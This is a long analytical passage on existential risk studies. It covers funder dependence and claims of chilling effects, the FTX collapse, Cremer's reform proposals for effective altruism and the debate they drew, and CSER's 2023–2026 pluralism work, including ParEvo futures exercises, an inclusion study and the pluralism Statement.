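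The records would also miss everyone who never applied, or who removed an awkward chapter before applying. An anonymous survey could reach some of them by asking researchers whether they had dropped or softened a criticism in the past few years, and why. Academics everywhere avoid annoying people who review their grants, so the survey should also ask researchers in fields with many funders, to find out whether the habit is more common in existential risk studies. No published survey makes that comparison.

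A foundation could check itself for bias more easily by sending a sample of proposals to outside referees who don't share its outlook and comparing their ratings with its own. If the outsiders rated the critical proposals much higher, that would show bias on one side or the other. The foundation would still have to look into why, but it would know where they disagreed.

Effective altruists have disagreed about whether they owe outsiders this kind of evidence. In one forum exchange, a commenter objected that critics expect more justification from people who try to help everyone than from people who don't try. Another replied that those with money and influence have an incentive to keep things as they are, and that a movement hoping to act for all of humanity needs other people's trust. The objection is fair as a complaint about tone, since nobody has to answer every critic point by point,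 but it is weaker as a response to requests for records. Public research councils commonly publish how many applications they receive and fund, and a private foundation that pays for much of a field has a comparable effect on what gets studied.

The evidence so far is testimony. Cremer and Kemp spoke under their own names, and Cremer reported that other effective altruists had thanked them privately but did not want to be associated with the paper. Beard and Torres had voiced the same suspicion in 2020. Nobody has documented a case in which a funder punished an author for *Democratising Risk*. Kemp continued to work at CSER, and the paper was republished in 2024 in an anthology co-edited by Beard, who is also at CSER. This is evidence against the worst fears, but it doesn't show that people didn't have them.

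An anonymous group of effective altruists later described a researcher in the movement who did not find it hostile to criticism and treated Cremer and Kemp's case as an exception. The group replied that there would naturally be few examples, because a chilling effect stops people from publishing. This is logical, but they could have given the same answer if there were no chilling effect. They offered one more example, their own decision to write anonymously.

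## Proposals to reform effective altruism after the FTX collapse

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become interested in effective altruism as an undergraduate and said he was getting rich to give nearly all his money away. In August 2022 Vox put his fortune at about $12.8 billion and the resources behind effective altruism at roughly $26.6 billion, so he may have accounted for almost half of that. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried had misused about $8 billion of his customers' money, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

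The collapse of FTX gave new weight to the complaint that existential risk studies, and effective altruism generally, depended on too few donors. In September 2022 an effective altruist writing as Sven Rone had warned that attacks on Bankman-Fried or on cryptocurrency could tarnish the movement. Rone entered the essay in the movement's criticism contest, but it won nothing. Carmichael (2023) calls the warning prescient in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone at the Future Fund, which paid for work on existential risk, had seen the threat to the fund's own existence.

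Professional investors put well over a billion dollars into FTX and missed the fraud too, so it is weaker evidence that effective altruists were unusually blind. The fraud also has no bearing on whether transhumanism or total utilitarianism is true. In May 2022, Cremer said on a podcast that the movement was hungry for power and blind to it. People later praised her foresight, but she agreed with those who said the remark was too general to count as a prediction.

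### What Cremer had asked for before the collapse

In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, published by Vox on 30 January 2023, Cremer wrote that in February 2022 she had taken MacAskill a list of measures against risky and unaccountable decisions by the movement's leaders and donors, and had argued for them for an hour in his office. She then emailed him and his Forethought Foundation, which promotes academic research on global priorities, the steps needed to at least test decentralised grant-making. MacAskill told her that opinion among the leaders was quite diverse. Nobody adopted any of her proposals, and she called herself "entirely unsuccessful".

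Readers have only her account of these conversations, but a later insider partly supports it. Zach Robinson became chief executive of the American arm of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed about a dozen of the movement's projects, in January 2023. He writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the charity's boards had begun to discuss reforms before the collapse but mostly took no significant steps until afterwards.

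Cremer thought effective altruists had trusted well-intentioned individuals to do a job that belongs to institutions, which should make it safe for people to be wrong. She did not blame longtermism or utilitarianism for the FTX collapse. This is a change of emphasis from *Democratising Risk*, which had traced much of the danger to the field's values.

She had seen this trust first-hand. In 2018, when she was a biology undergraduate, a senior effective altruist suggested she move across the Atlantic to trade cryptocurrency for good causes. She flew to Oxford to interview with Bankman-Fried for a job at Alameda, his trading firm. A central figure in the movement had picked all the candidates, who were effective altruists. Halfway through a day of trading exercises, she gave up the idea. The firm's link with the movement had made working for an unknown employer look like a chance to do good.

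The following year she received a leaked draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's coordinating body. Staff there were testing a score called "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value" on people who attended its conferences. People with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only those with an IQ above 120 gained any. People working on poverty or climate change got low scores, and people working on AI or for the movement's own organisations got the highest. The person behind the scheme told Cremer that it had been a trial and was over. He agreed that the movement's members should hear about it but, she writes, nobody told them. She had already seen this private attempt to measure "value alignment" when she looked for a public definition of the term for her 2020 essay and found none.

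### The list of reforms

Cremer set out her proposals in *EA Structural Reforms*, a short document in which she thanks Kemp for his input. She wrote it after funders replied to *Democratising Risk* by saying they wanted to support critical work, and she sent it to funders before making it public. List A contains ideas she was "pretty sure about", for which she wanted the movement to hire somebody full time. List B contains ideas she thought deserved research before anyone decided on them. She gave almost no reasons for her proposals, but offered to write them out if she got a clear signal that it was worth her time.

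Surprisingly, collective decisions about funding are on List A, while taking control of strategy and hiring away from directors is on List B. List B also includes giving good journalists full access to the movement's institutions, and a "counter foundation" to investigate effective altruism and other philanthropy, with a guaranteed minimum budget tied to the movement's other spending.

Whistle-blower protection is on List A. Cremer wanted legal, financial and social support for people who reveal information in the public interest. An employee who finds that her director is misusing a grant may depend on the same circle of people for her salary, her next job and her flat, and she could lose all three by reporting him. Under such a scheme, an independent lawyer could tell her what she may disclose, and a fund could pay her rent while she looks for other work. But a scheme for the movement's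 own organisations would not have covered FTX, and the few people who knew about the fraud were mostly taking part in it. In March 2023 *Time* reported that people had repeatedly warned leaders of the movement about Bankman-Fried years earlier. If so, the movement lacked anyone with a duty to investigate such warnings.

She also wanted comprehensive reporting of conflicts of interest in grant-making. A grant-maker would declare any personal or financial tie to an applicant and would normally leave the decision to colleagues. According to *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique of January 2023, statements published in August 2019 revealed that the movement's Long-Term Future Fund had made several grants to grant-makers' housemates and friends. Disclosure lets outsiders notice such grants, but declaring ties and stepping aside works less well in a small community. If each of five grant-makers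 has a tie to 30% of applicants, at least one of them will have to step aside in about 83% of decisions. Cremer pointed out that the energy company Enron evaded the rules even though it reported its conflicts thoroughly. Disclosure can still help readers judge what they read. Alongside her own article, Vox disclosed that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had given its Future Perfect section a grant, which Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) put at $200,000.

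The proposal most relevant to the FTX collapse was that each institution should halve its reliance on the movement's funders within five years. Cremer's stated reason was that researchers would then have to convince outsiders that their work was good. It would also limit the damage when a donor failed. The target is demanding. A centre with a budget of £2 million that gets 80% of it from effective altruist funders would have to cut that share to 40%. If its budget stayed the same, its other income would have to triple, from £400,000 to £1.2 million. To keep all its existing grants from those funders, it would have to raise £2.4 million elsewhere, six times as much as before.

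Her most ambitious proposal was for groups to make funding decisions collectively within five years. She proposed starting with small pots of money in a safe area and distributing them by different methods, while random samples of effective altruists reviewed the decisions of an existing committee. Every method would include a public exchange of arguments followed by a vote, and subject experts would always take part. One voting method she suggested is quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes for a proposal uses *n*² credits. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes for one project or five votes for each of four, so voters can show strong support for one project but cast fewer votes in total if they do. Collective decisions would address the problem of a few people deciding alone, and trying several methods on small sums would show which ones work before much depends on them.

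Cremer also wanted less secrecy and deference around leaders. She asked for more openness about who attends the leaders' private forum, and for debates in place of the "fireside chats" in which leaders answered friendly questions at conferences. She also proposed that once a year all effective altruists could post concerns about the central organisations and vote on them, with an organisation promising in advance to address the most popular. Admiration for leaders gave Bankman-Fried a platform. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, interviewed him for three and a half hours on subjects well beyond finance.

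A vote might not have exposed Bankman-Fried. *Doing EA Better* describes a forum comment that gave well-evidenced reasons for caution about him. Other users heavily downvoted it, and its author eventually deleted it. The forum gives more weight to established users' votes, so a vote with equal weights might have gone differently, but most members probably admired a man who was promising them billions.

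### The argument over donors' money

*Doing EA Better* appeared about two weeks before Cremer's article. Roughly ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, wrote it under the name ConcernedEAs. They started it in the summer of 2022 and had written most of its more than 20,000 words when FTX failed. Like Cremer in 2020, they said that effective altruists welcomed only shallow criticism, such as an argument that a charity deserves a 12% higher rating.

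ConcernedEAs adopted much of Cremer's list, marked her ideas in italics and added deadlines. They wanted whistle-blower schemes within six months and independent audits within a year. They went further than Cremer on power, proposing to let members elect and remove leaders, break up the big funding bodies within three years, and make people wait about five years before moving between a funder and an organisation it had funded. They also wanted donors to commit a large share of their wealth to trusts that the movement's organisations controlled.

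ConcernedEAs' best example was MacAskill's attempt in 2022 to put Bankman-Fried in touch with Musk about joining the purchase of Twitter. They pointed out that Bankman-Fried had pledged his fortune to effective altruism, so the purchase could have taken a lot of money from other projects, and asked what an assembly of members would have said.

Nick Whitaker would say that Bankman-Fried's money was his own to give. In *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, Whitaker (2023) argued that a foundation which takes advice from a movement does not owe it control. He also argued that members could not force a foundation to share control. If organisations agreed to refuse money from Open Philanthropy, their staff would risk their livelihoods, and new donors would avoid a movement that threatened its supporters. He thought that Open Philanthropy's leaders, who worked full time on these questions,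 would choose better than people picked by lot, and that nobody had explained why democracy would do better. He did accept more openness and community input at EA Funds, a set of grant-making funds inside Effective Ventures, because it was a project of the movement and not of an outside donor.

Whitaker also asked who belonged to "the community". Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy, replied that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal but dropped it because of this question. He had consulted Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who had since started a group that favours choosing decision-makers by lot. Rosenstein thought a fair electorate could be defined only by place or by including the whole world. Moskovitz worried that people would join to capture the money, and mentioned a 2015 attempt to take over the Sierra Club, an environmental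 organisation. Effective altruists also disagreed about whether animals count.

Moskovitz conceded that his research had been shallow, but said he could not think of a non-geographic democracy that clearly worked well. Trade unions and co-operatives are reasonable candidates, since their members elect leaders without living in one place. But their members mostly pay for what they vote on, whereas effective altruists would be voting on how to spend Moskovitz's money.

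One commenter, who worked at the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that some of the donors' money did not belong to them alone. Many effective altruists had given up high earnings to work directly on the movement's problems, trusting others to earn money and share it. Lightcone, for example, paid its staff 30% less than they could have made in industry. On this view, donors who kept complete control of their money would be breaking a tacit agreement. The argument applies most strongly to people who took up lucrative careers under that agreement, and less to a billionaire who discovered the movement later. As the commenter recognised, it also doesn't lead to democracy, because people would own shares in proportion to the good they had done.

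### Whether spending on everyone's risks creates a duty to everyone

The underlying question in this dispute is who is entitled to a say when a private donor spends money on dangers that face all of humanity. Property rights settle only part of it. Someone who owns a field and a stock of explosives may still need permission to store the explosives there if a school is next door. Whitaker is right that Moskovitz may decide whether to give his money away, but that does not entitle anyone to use the money in ways that endanger third parties without asking them.

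A foundation that buys better masks for hospitals endangers nobody, so it would be unreasonable to require a worldwide vote first. A foundation that pays for experiments to make a virus spread more easily does endanger people, and would owe them the same justification as a government that funded the experiments. Many grants fall between these cases. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant was meant to make advanced AI safer, but if it also helped OpenAI build powerful systems sooner, it affected people who had no part in the decision. Nobody could be sure in advance which effect would be larger.

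Commenters under Whitaker's post debated whether a common argument for democracy applies to effective altruism. Political theorists often justify democracy by saying that states force people to obey, so the people must have some control over the state. A foundation doesn't force anyone to obey, but one commenter replied that a movement trying to influence the whole world's future has enough power for the argument to apply anyway. Another objected that, by that reasoning, a powerful country would have to give a vote to all the foreigners it influences. The same commenter added that the argument would put the movement's funds under global control, whereas the reformers wanted control by its members.

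This last objection is a serious problem for both reform lists. If effective altruists must answer to everyone because their decisions affect everyone, then everyone affected has a claim to a say. Another commenter argued that effective altruists have no better claim than Kenyans to decide how Kenya gets mosquito nets. Transferring decisions from two chief executives to a few thousand members would still exclude almost all of humanity. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made a similar point and thought the better argument for reform was about judgement, which might favour giving more people budgets to distribute. Cremer's list allows for some decisions to include people "beyond" the movement, and ConcernedEAs said that projects should involve the people they affect, but most of the detailed mechanisms in both lists are for members. The research on diverse teams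 gives mixed evidence that such groups judge better than experts.

Tax relief gives the public another claim on large foundations. The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that these foundations exercise power with little accountability, and that the state subsidises them through this relief. On his view, the public can therefore expect openness and a real benefit from them, though this hardly justifies letting it choose each grant.

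Donors can answer to people by letting them overrule decisions, or by publishing what they do, giving reasons and hearing complaints. Everyone whom a donor's project puts in danger has a claim to the power to overrule. No foundation can organise a world election, so the only practical way to provide that power is through governments, whose laws can bind privately funded laboratories and companies as well as public ones. Because of their influence, donors who dominate a field should publish what they do, give reasons and hear complaints even if none of their grants is dangerous. Moskovitz went some way towards this when he suggested an appeals board for complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation.

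### What organisations adopted, tried and refused

Effective Ventures changed the most. According to Robinson, it strengthened its protections for whistle-blowers, formalised conflict-of-interest reporting for its board members and chief executives, and began checking the backgrounds of donors who gave above a certain amount. It also hired more lawyers and finance staff. Previously it had one in-house lawyer, who started in July 2022. All the members of its two boards left, for various reasons, and their replacements had more experience of running organisations and less of philosophy. An outside investigation by the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Robinson says that some of these reforms had other causes, including an allegation of sexual misconduct against a board member.

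The reforms made after the collapse match several of Cremer's proposals, but any competent charity would make them after a scandal. Members got no vote, and for a time they got less information because lawyers advised Effective Ventures to restrict what staff and board members said in public. The boards then decided to close Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity, and make its projects independent. This reduced the chance that one project's troubles would endanger another, but it did not decentralise the movement's funding, which came mainly from elsewhere.

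A separate project looked at reform across the movement. Its organisers first called it a "task force" but dropped the name because it sounded too official. One of its three members worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and another at Open Philanthropy (*Update on project on reforms at EA organizations*, 2023). Wise, Gooen and Donald reported the results that November in *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (2023). They had interviewed about 20 people, catalogued nearly all of the past year's forum posts on reform and given advice on boards and conflicts of interest. This took roughly two person-months, which is very little for a movement that had just lost billions of dollars in expected donations. They found few "clear wins", because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a reform would do good or harm. More varied funders seemed clearly better but hard to find. They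 also wanted a comprehensive investigation of the movement's links with FTX, and knew of nobody who was doing one.

Young (2023), in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, invited forum users to vote for or against each proposed reform. This was a rough version of Cremer's forum of concerns, but no organisation had promised to act on the result. In 2023 and 2024 the forum also held a "Donation Election", in which users voted on how to divide a fund among charities. This was close to the first step of Cremer's plan for collective funding, although the sums were far smaller than Open Philanthropy's.

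Moskovitz had refused the larger version, and Open Philanthropy's own staff kept control of its grant decisions. *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) announced that Open Philanthropy would match donations to EA Funds while the two organisations became more independent of each other. This reduced Open Philanthropy's control but still tied the funds' income to its money. According to a forum post of December 2024, it was "nearly impossible" for the movement's larger organisations to diversify their funding in the short to medium term. As of late 2026, there is no public sign of a counter foundation or of elected leaders at the movement's main institutions.

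Effective altruism's donors may change without any reform. jenn (2025), in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, wrote that many people working in AI knew about effective altruism and intended to give, and that Anthropic's staff might soon be able to sell their shares. Fedorov, in *The Quiet Rebuilding of Effective Altruism After FTX*, describes a movement preparing for billions of dollars from such people. Research is less likely to offend a thousand donors at once than a single donor. But if most of the new donors' wealth is in the shares of a few AI companies, their fortunes will rise and fall together, and they will be paying for research into the dangers of their own employers' products.

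## Pluralism as a programme in Cambridge, 2023 to 2026

While effective altruists argued over who should control their donors' money, researchers at CSER tried to change existential risk studies from inside a university. They had no say in Open Philanthropy's grants, but they could decide whom to invite to Cambridge, what to publish and what to ask their colleagues. SJ Beard led most of this work. In May 2022 Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and Beard posted *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, a working paper about the field, which they also turned into a book chapter. Beard also ran two studies of people who work in the field.

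### Ten researchers write the field's future

In spring 2022, a few months after *Democratising Risk* came out, ten researchers used ParEvo to imagine possible futures for existential risk studies. ParEvo is a website for writing branching stories about the future in groups, built in 2019 by the evaluation consultant Rick Davies. Davies, Beard and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo*. The organiser writes an opening paragraph, and each participant adds a second one without seeing what the others are writing. In each later round, everyone reads all the versions, picks one and adds the next paragraph. A version that nobody picks ends, and a version that several people pick splits into several stories.

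Suppose that in the opening paragraph the field's largest donor has gone bankrupt. Ann writes that governments step in, Ben that the research centres merge, and Cleo that the best people leave for industry. In the next round Ann and Ben both continue the government story, Ann with generous public grants and Ben with a ministry that censors results, while Cleo continues the merger. Nobody continues the story about people leaving for industry, so it ends. The group now has three stories, and governments step in in two of them.

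Davies, Hobson and colleagues (2023) report in *ParEvo* that the ten participants were mostly early in their careers and were in Cambridge for a visitors' programme that followed a CSER conference. The participants met every day but wrote anonymously. If deep disagreement carries penalties, as Cremer had argued, anonymity was useful because a participant could write a story in which effective altruism collapses without signing it.

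CSER had already used the method in late 2021 with experts on the governance of biological research. Davies and colleagues give figures for both groups:

| | Biological research | Future of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 10 |
| Paragraphs written, out of those expected | 93% of 88 | 96% of 80 |
| Stories at the end, after eight rounds | 11 | 9 |
| First-round versions with a surviving story | 4 | 2 |
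| Links connecting the surviving stories (a measure of distance) | 53 | 30 |
| Possible pairings of one writer building on another that occurred | 61% | 70% |
| Opposite verdicts on the same story | 3 (2 on desirability) | 4 (3 on likelihood) |

Davies and colleagues think the second group was slightly more exploratory, meaning that it developed many different stories instead of refining one. Their own figures suggest the opposite. The researchers who wrote about their own field borrowed from one another more widely, but nearly all of their first-round ideas died out and the surviving stories were more alike. Davies and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell, because participants could not see which version the others were choosing.

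At the end, participants picked the stories about the field's future that they found most and least likely, and most and least desirable. Three stories were picked as most likely by some people and least likely by others, but only one was picked as both most and least desirable. If ten people each picked one of nine stories as most likely and another as least likely at random, about four stories would get both verdicts. So the group agreed about what was likely hardly more than they would have by guessing, but agreed rather more about what they hoped for. This fits badly with the idea that the field is divided mainly over values. But ten people is a very small sample, and visitors whom CSER had invited may share hopes that their colleagues elsewhere do not.

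In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) sorted the results under three themes: conflict and rapprochement, who brings about change, and how the stories end. They believe nobody had applied these methods to the field's own future before, although its members often recommend them to others. Fourteen people wrote the paper, including Kemp, researchers from London, Oxford, Germany and Australia, and a member of the international Red Cross federation. They concluded that the community needs ways to resolve conflicts, which is unsurprising so soon after the quarrel over *Democratising Risk*. They also wanted better plans for how research might affect the risks themselves, and more thought about the community's goals and how it would recognise progress, which it would need to do to judge whether pluralism is helping.

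CSER later advised other organisers that ParEvo can be enjoyable but also stressful and time-consuming, and that some participants would like to help design the exercise and analyse the results. These participants had a say in the stories but not in the questions, and their complaint is a smaller version of the one made against the field as a whole.

### Who feels marginal, and why

Beard's second study was about who feels at home in the field. *New Survey into Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies* (2022), CSER's call for responses, appeared on 17 November 2022, six days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The survey had five short, optional questions, and for four of them people could choose from a list, write their own answer or do both. Beard wanted to hear from people outside the field as well as inside it, including anyone who felt excluded by it. Suzy Levy, a consultant on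 diversity and inclusion, helped to run the study, and the University of Cambridge funded it through a fellowship. Beard and Levy also carried out a dozen interviews, some at CSER.

In *Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, Beard and Levy report many different experiences of marginalisation and exclusion, with subtle and complex effects on the field. Few researchers felt confident dealing with these issues, and the field was struggling with "high profile unfolding events". That winter's events included the collapse of FTX and, in January 2023, Bostrom's apology for a racist message he had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s.

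*Study on Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, a summary for CSER, describes one way people become marginalised. Some interviewees struggled to get funding, and others had become unwilling to ask certain funders for it. People in this position may lose contacts as well as money, or narrow the scope of their work. Interviewees thought this might be limiting the field's growth and creativity.

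This is the closest thing to independent support for Cremer's account of researchers who hold back because of funders. It also includes people who never apply, whom grant records would miss. But researchers may be unwilling to ask for money for different reasons, such as fear that a funder will punish their opinions or disapproval of how the funder got its money.

Hearing about the problem from "some" of a dozen interviewees also cannot show how common it is. If only one researcher in ten had experienced it, there would still be a 72% chance that at least one of 12 randomly chosen interviewees would report it. If half had, the chance would be almost 100%. The interviewees were not a random sample either, because survey respondents could volunteer, and people with a grievance have more reason to do so.

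Beard and Levy made recommendations about representation, research design, funding and leadership, respectful dialogue, and research culture. CSER published the summary with a note that the opinions were not necessarily the centre's own. Its director, the historian Matthew Connelly, was more supportive in CSER's announcement, saying the project showed that "we have work to do" and calling inclusion one of the centre's top priorities.

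### The workshop and the Statement

From 11 to 14 May 2023, CSER and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute held a joint workshop on "pluralisms" in existential risk studies. Its hosts were Beard, Gideon Futerman of Oxford and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Oxford institute and a prominent transhumanist. CSER's published programme covered how researchers produce evidence and why anyone should rely on it, the governance of risks, the stories people tell about catastrophe, ethics, methods and the social organisation of the field.

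They met at Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, to discuss widening the field. Effective Ventures had bought the house as a conference centre with a grant from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor. The choice of venue can be read as evidence of the field's dependence on that donor or of the donor's tolerance, and it probably shows some of both.

Eighteen of the participants released the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* on 15 August (Futerman and colleagues, 2023). Futerman coordinated it and wrote most of it. The signatories say that the field is not yet pluralistic enough and accept responsibility for trying to make it so. They do not all endorse every point, and they list disagreements about methods, what counts as evidence, how to weigh it, ethics, politics, visions of the future and the definition of existential risk.

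They give four reasons for working together anyway. The evidence is too sparse to decide between approaches, so the field should pursue several. Disagreement can produce ideas that nobody would have had alone. Reducing risk is partly political, and broad coalitions have more political strength. Finally, nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right, so the field should hear from people who hold different ones.

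Their practical aims are to draw on neglected disciplines such as anthropology, archaeology and peace studies, to include people who do not count as experts, and to bring in researchers from outside the United States and northern Europe. They also want "the community", rather than a few funders, to have the power to support different approaches. They admit that this will take time and money, that the most influential people will have to give up some power, and that there will be more conflict in the field and priorities will be harder to agree on.

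This covers only one of Cremer and Kemp's two proposals. The signatories promise variety and want to share funding power more widely among researchers, but do not propose a public vote on the field's recommendations.

The signatories are fairly varied in outlook, and include both Sandberg and David Thorstad, an Oxford philosopher who has published many criticisms of longtermism. They are less varied geographically. Seven of the 18 gave an affiliation at Oxford or Cambridge, and every university on the list is in Britain, Germany or the United States. Mónica Ulloa Ruiz, who works for an organisation on global catastrophic risks in the Spanish-speaking world, translated the text into Spanish. Cremer, Kemp, Bostrom and Ord are not on the list, but their absence is little evidence of their opinions, because Futerman collected signatures only from people who had attended the workshop.

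### How readers received it

Futerman posted the Statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where most of the long replies were critical. One commenter called it "applause-lighting", meaning a string of phrases everybody claps for, and asked which neglected views deserved more attention and which deserved their neglect. Halstead, whose work on climate change Cremer and Kemp had criticised, described a pattern he had seen before, in which someone says that diversity is a strength and someone else points out that homophobes and supporters of Donald Trump are also rare in the movement. The first person concedes that some kinds of diversity are bad, but a later post repeats the original claim. Halstead argued that the claim has no content without a rule for how much diversity is enough, because everyone already accepts that some kinds are good and some are not.

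Futerman agreed that racists have no place in the community and that deciding where to draw the line is hard. The Statement was vague partly so that people with very different views could sign it, and Futerman expected a more varied community to work out its own limits over time. This answer is incomplete, because the people already in the community when the discussion begins will have the most influence on those limits.

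Another commenter gave a better reply to Halstead. It can be obvious that a field needs more of something even if nobody knows the ideal amount. The Statement's argument about hedging makes this more exact. Suppose that ten teams are working on a problem, that only one of three approaches can solve it, and that a team using the right approach has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one team succeeds depends on how the teams are divided and on how good the evidence is:

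| Evidence about the approaches | All ten teams on the favourite | Teams split 4, 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally plausible | 30% | 52% |
| One is 80% likely to be right, the others 10% each | 71% | 57% |

Spreading the teams across approaches nearly doubles the chance of success when the evidence favours none of them, and lowers it when the evidence clearly favours one. The disagreement over the Statement therefore depends largely on a factual question, which is how strongly the evidence favours any one approach. The signatories think there is no decisive case for a single approach. A reader who thinks the case for one is already strong should want fewer alternatives, though anyone who thinks so because their colleagues do has reason to check the evidence.

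Halstead also claimed that the main aim of CSER's dissenters was to fold effective altruism into Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement. Futerman rejected this, noting that the Statement was about a research field, not effective altruism, and that CSER's work on classifying global catastrophes has little to do with protest. A commenter who described CSER's internal meetings wrote that activist views are more common there than at similar centres, but that participants in whole-group discussions regularly reject them as the majority position. The commenter added that some groups are better at making themselves heard outside CSER and crowd out quieter dissenters. If so, being open to different views is not enough for pluralism, because outsiders can take the most vocal minority to represent the whole centre.

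In an exchange central to the democratic argument, Halstead asked what Futerman would do if most voters doubted climate science and wanted to repeal every climate policy. He saw a conflict between radical democracy, which would require accepting repeal, and respect for peer-reviewed research, which would require opposing it. The conflict is smaller than he suggests, since a democrat can believe the scientists, campaign for climate policy and still accept losing the vote. But a democrat does have to accept that a fair procedure will sometimes increase a risk, which Cremer and Kemp's confidence that voters will be cautious tends to obscure.

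Futerman was more specific in the comments than in the Statement, and suggested that a field that discussed both solar geoengineering and AI would have considered pausing AI much sooner. At least one case supports this, as Kemp, who had studied geoengineering, was already asking about a moratorium on AI in 2021.

Other commenters worried about merit. One wrote that the more qualities a funder selects for at once, the less well it can select for each, and that applicants from rich countries have usually had more chances to develop the relevant skills. Futerman replied that funders could hold a lottery among all proposals above a minimum standard, and pointed to the Degrees Initiative, which supports geoengineering researchers in developing countries. Futerman said it had built the largest such team in the world for less than the budget of a Cambridge fellowship programme. A commenter who hoped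 to work on these questions in Nigeria agreed with the signatories in principle but could not see how their ideas would be put into practice, and asked for help paying for his bar exams.

### Two books and a reprinted paper

CSER's books are a more lasting result. Beard edited *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), an introduction to the field, with Martin Rees and two others, and *An Anthology of Global Risk* with Tom Hobson. Both are free to read online, so students can use them even if their library cannot afford academic books.

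The 2023 book treats inclusion as a question of safety as well as fairness. In their chapter, Sheri Wells-Jensen and Beard argue that disabled people have a lot to contribute to managing risks, as well as being vulnerable in a disaster. For example, somebody who depends on a ventilator at home has probably planned for a long power cut, unlike most of her neighbours. This argument is easier to check than the general claim that varied teams think better, because it is about a specific group and the knowledge its members are likely to have.

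In the book's *Afterword*, Beard (2023) presents this kind of work as part of the field's third wave. The contributors include engineers, volcanologists, lawyers, economists, NASA's planetary defence officer and the head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Beard says third-wave scholars hold diverse views but have often "coalesced" around the systems approach. Replacing one shared framework with another would not make the field more pluralist. Beard guards against this by noting that other scholars, including Cremer and Kemp, tell the field's history differently.

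The anthology reprints *Democratising Risk* as its second chapter, directly after Beard and Torres's history. The argument is the same as in 2021, but the new list of "highlights" at the top is blunter than the original abstract. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp wrote that existing approaches "perhaps even run the risk of increasing harm". In the 2024 highlights they write that the field "currently poses a high level of 'response risk'". They also write there that the techno-utopian approach does not represent the values of most human beings, though in the chapter itself they say only that it is "likely a rare view".

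They did not update some of their evidence. The chapter still uses citation counts from May 2021 and the older of the two surveys of philosophers, and it still describes Boris Johnson as prime minister. They should have used newer numbers because they call for replicable risk analysis, though the argument would not have changed much.

Cremer and Kemp also write in the 2024 text that there still appears to be no coherent alternative to the techno-utopian approach. A year earlier, Beard had written that new researchers were trying to develop distinct alternatives. Both claims can be true if the newer work has produced frameworks but no agreed definition. In that case, the programme has so far added approaches to the field without replacing the definition that Cremer and Kemp objected to.

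### Judging the practice

CSER has gone further on diversity than on the other changes that Cremer and Kemp asked for. Its contributors come from many disciplines, it made inclusion a key goal of its 2024 conference, and it has a working group on wellbeing and equality. According to CSER, this group has written guidelines for inclusive events, prepared a staff statement on workplace accommodations and organised mental health training. The centre's policy of appointing people for their "aptitude and ability" does not support Halstead's fear that calls for diversity mean hiring by demographic group.

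These measures help people who already work at CSER or come to its events. A policy against discrimination cannot make a grant-maker in San Francisco more open to a paper she thinks is wrong, and it does little for people who never reach Cambridge.

CSER's master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience may matter more in the long run, because its graduates could be running research centres in 20 years. A course can teach five ethical theories and still draw nearly all its students from families able to pay Cambridge's fees, which are much higher for most overseas students. The number of scholarships the university offers, and who receives them, will therefore do more than the syllabus to determine whether the degree brings a wider range of people into the field.

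The evidence on funding from the programme itself is mixed. The university paid for the study of inclusion, which gave Beard and Levy some independence when their interviewees talked about funders. The workshop used a venue that Open Philanthropy had paid for. Adding donors would not meet Cremer's target of halving reliance on the movement's funders if one of them still covered most of the costs.

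The programme did least for democratic legitimacy. Researchers attended the workshop and wrote the branching stories, and the survey was for people who knew the field. ParEvo could involve the public, since anyone with an internet connection can add a paragraph, and other organisations have used it with school students and UN volunteers. But however many people took part, they would be helping researchers imagine futures, not deciding which risks to accept.

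The programme also depended heavily on a few people, which made it less secure than one built on courses, budgets and rules that outlast the person who started it. The Oxford institute that co-hosted the workshop closed 11 months after the event. Beard ran the ParEvo exercise, co-wrote the inclusion study, co-hosted the workshop, signed the Statement and edited both books. Beard's profile at the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, now lists them as a research affiliate of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which includes CSER, and as a senior fellow of Microsoft's AI Economy Institute.

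### Whether a plural field needs shared standards

A field can have so many approaches that its members no longer share any way of finding out who is wrong. Futerman raised this as an objection to the Statement, asking why the community should not include people who believe that God will bring about the apocalypse, and how anyone should decide when two methods give different answers. The signatories say several times that research should be "evidence-based", but they also say that they differ on what should count as evidence, so the phrase cannot serve as a standard.

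The harm would be practical as well as intellectual. If a minister had money for one programme and asked the field whether to spend it on pandemics or volcanoes, one researcher might answer with expected value, another with a map of failing systems, and a third might say that the question reflects the wrong priorities. The minister could reasonably conclude that nobody knows and ask a consultancy instead. The techno-utopian approach, whatever its faults, gave people a common vocabulary and a ranking of risks.

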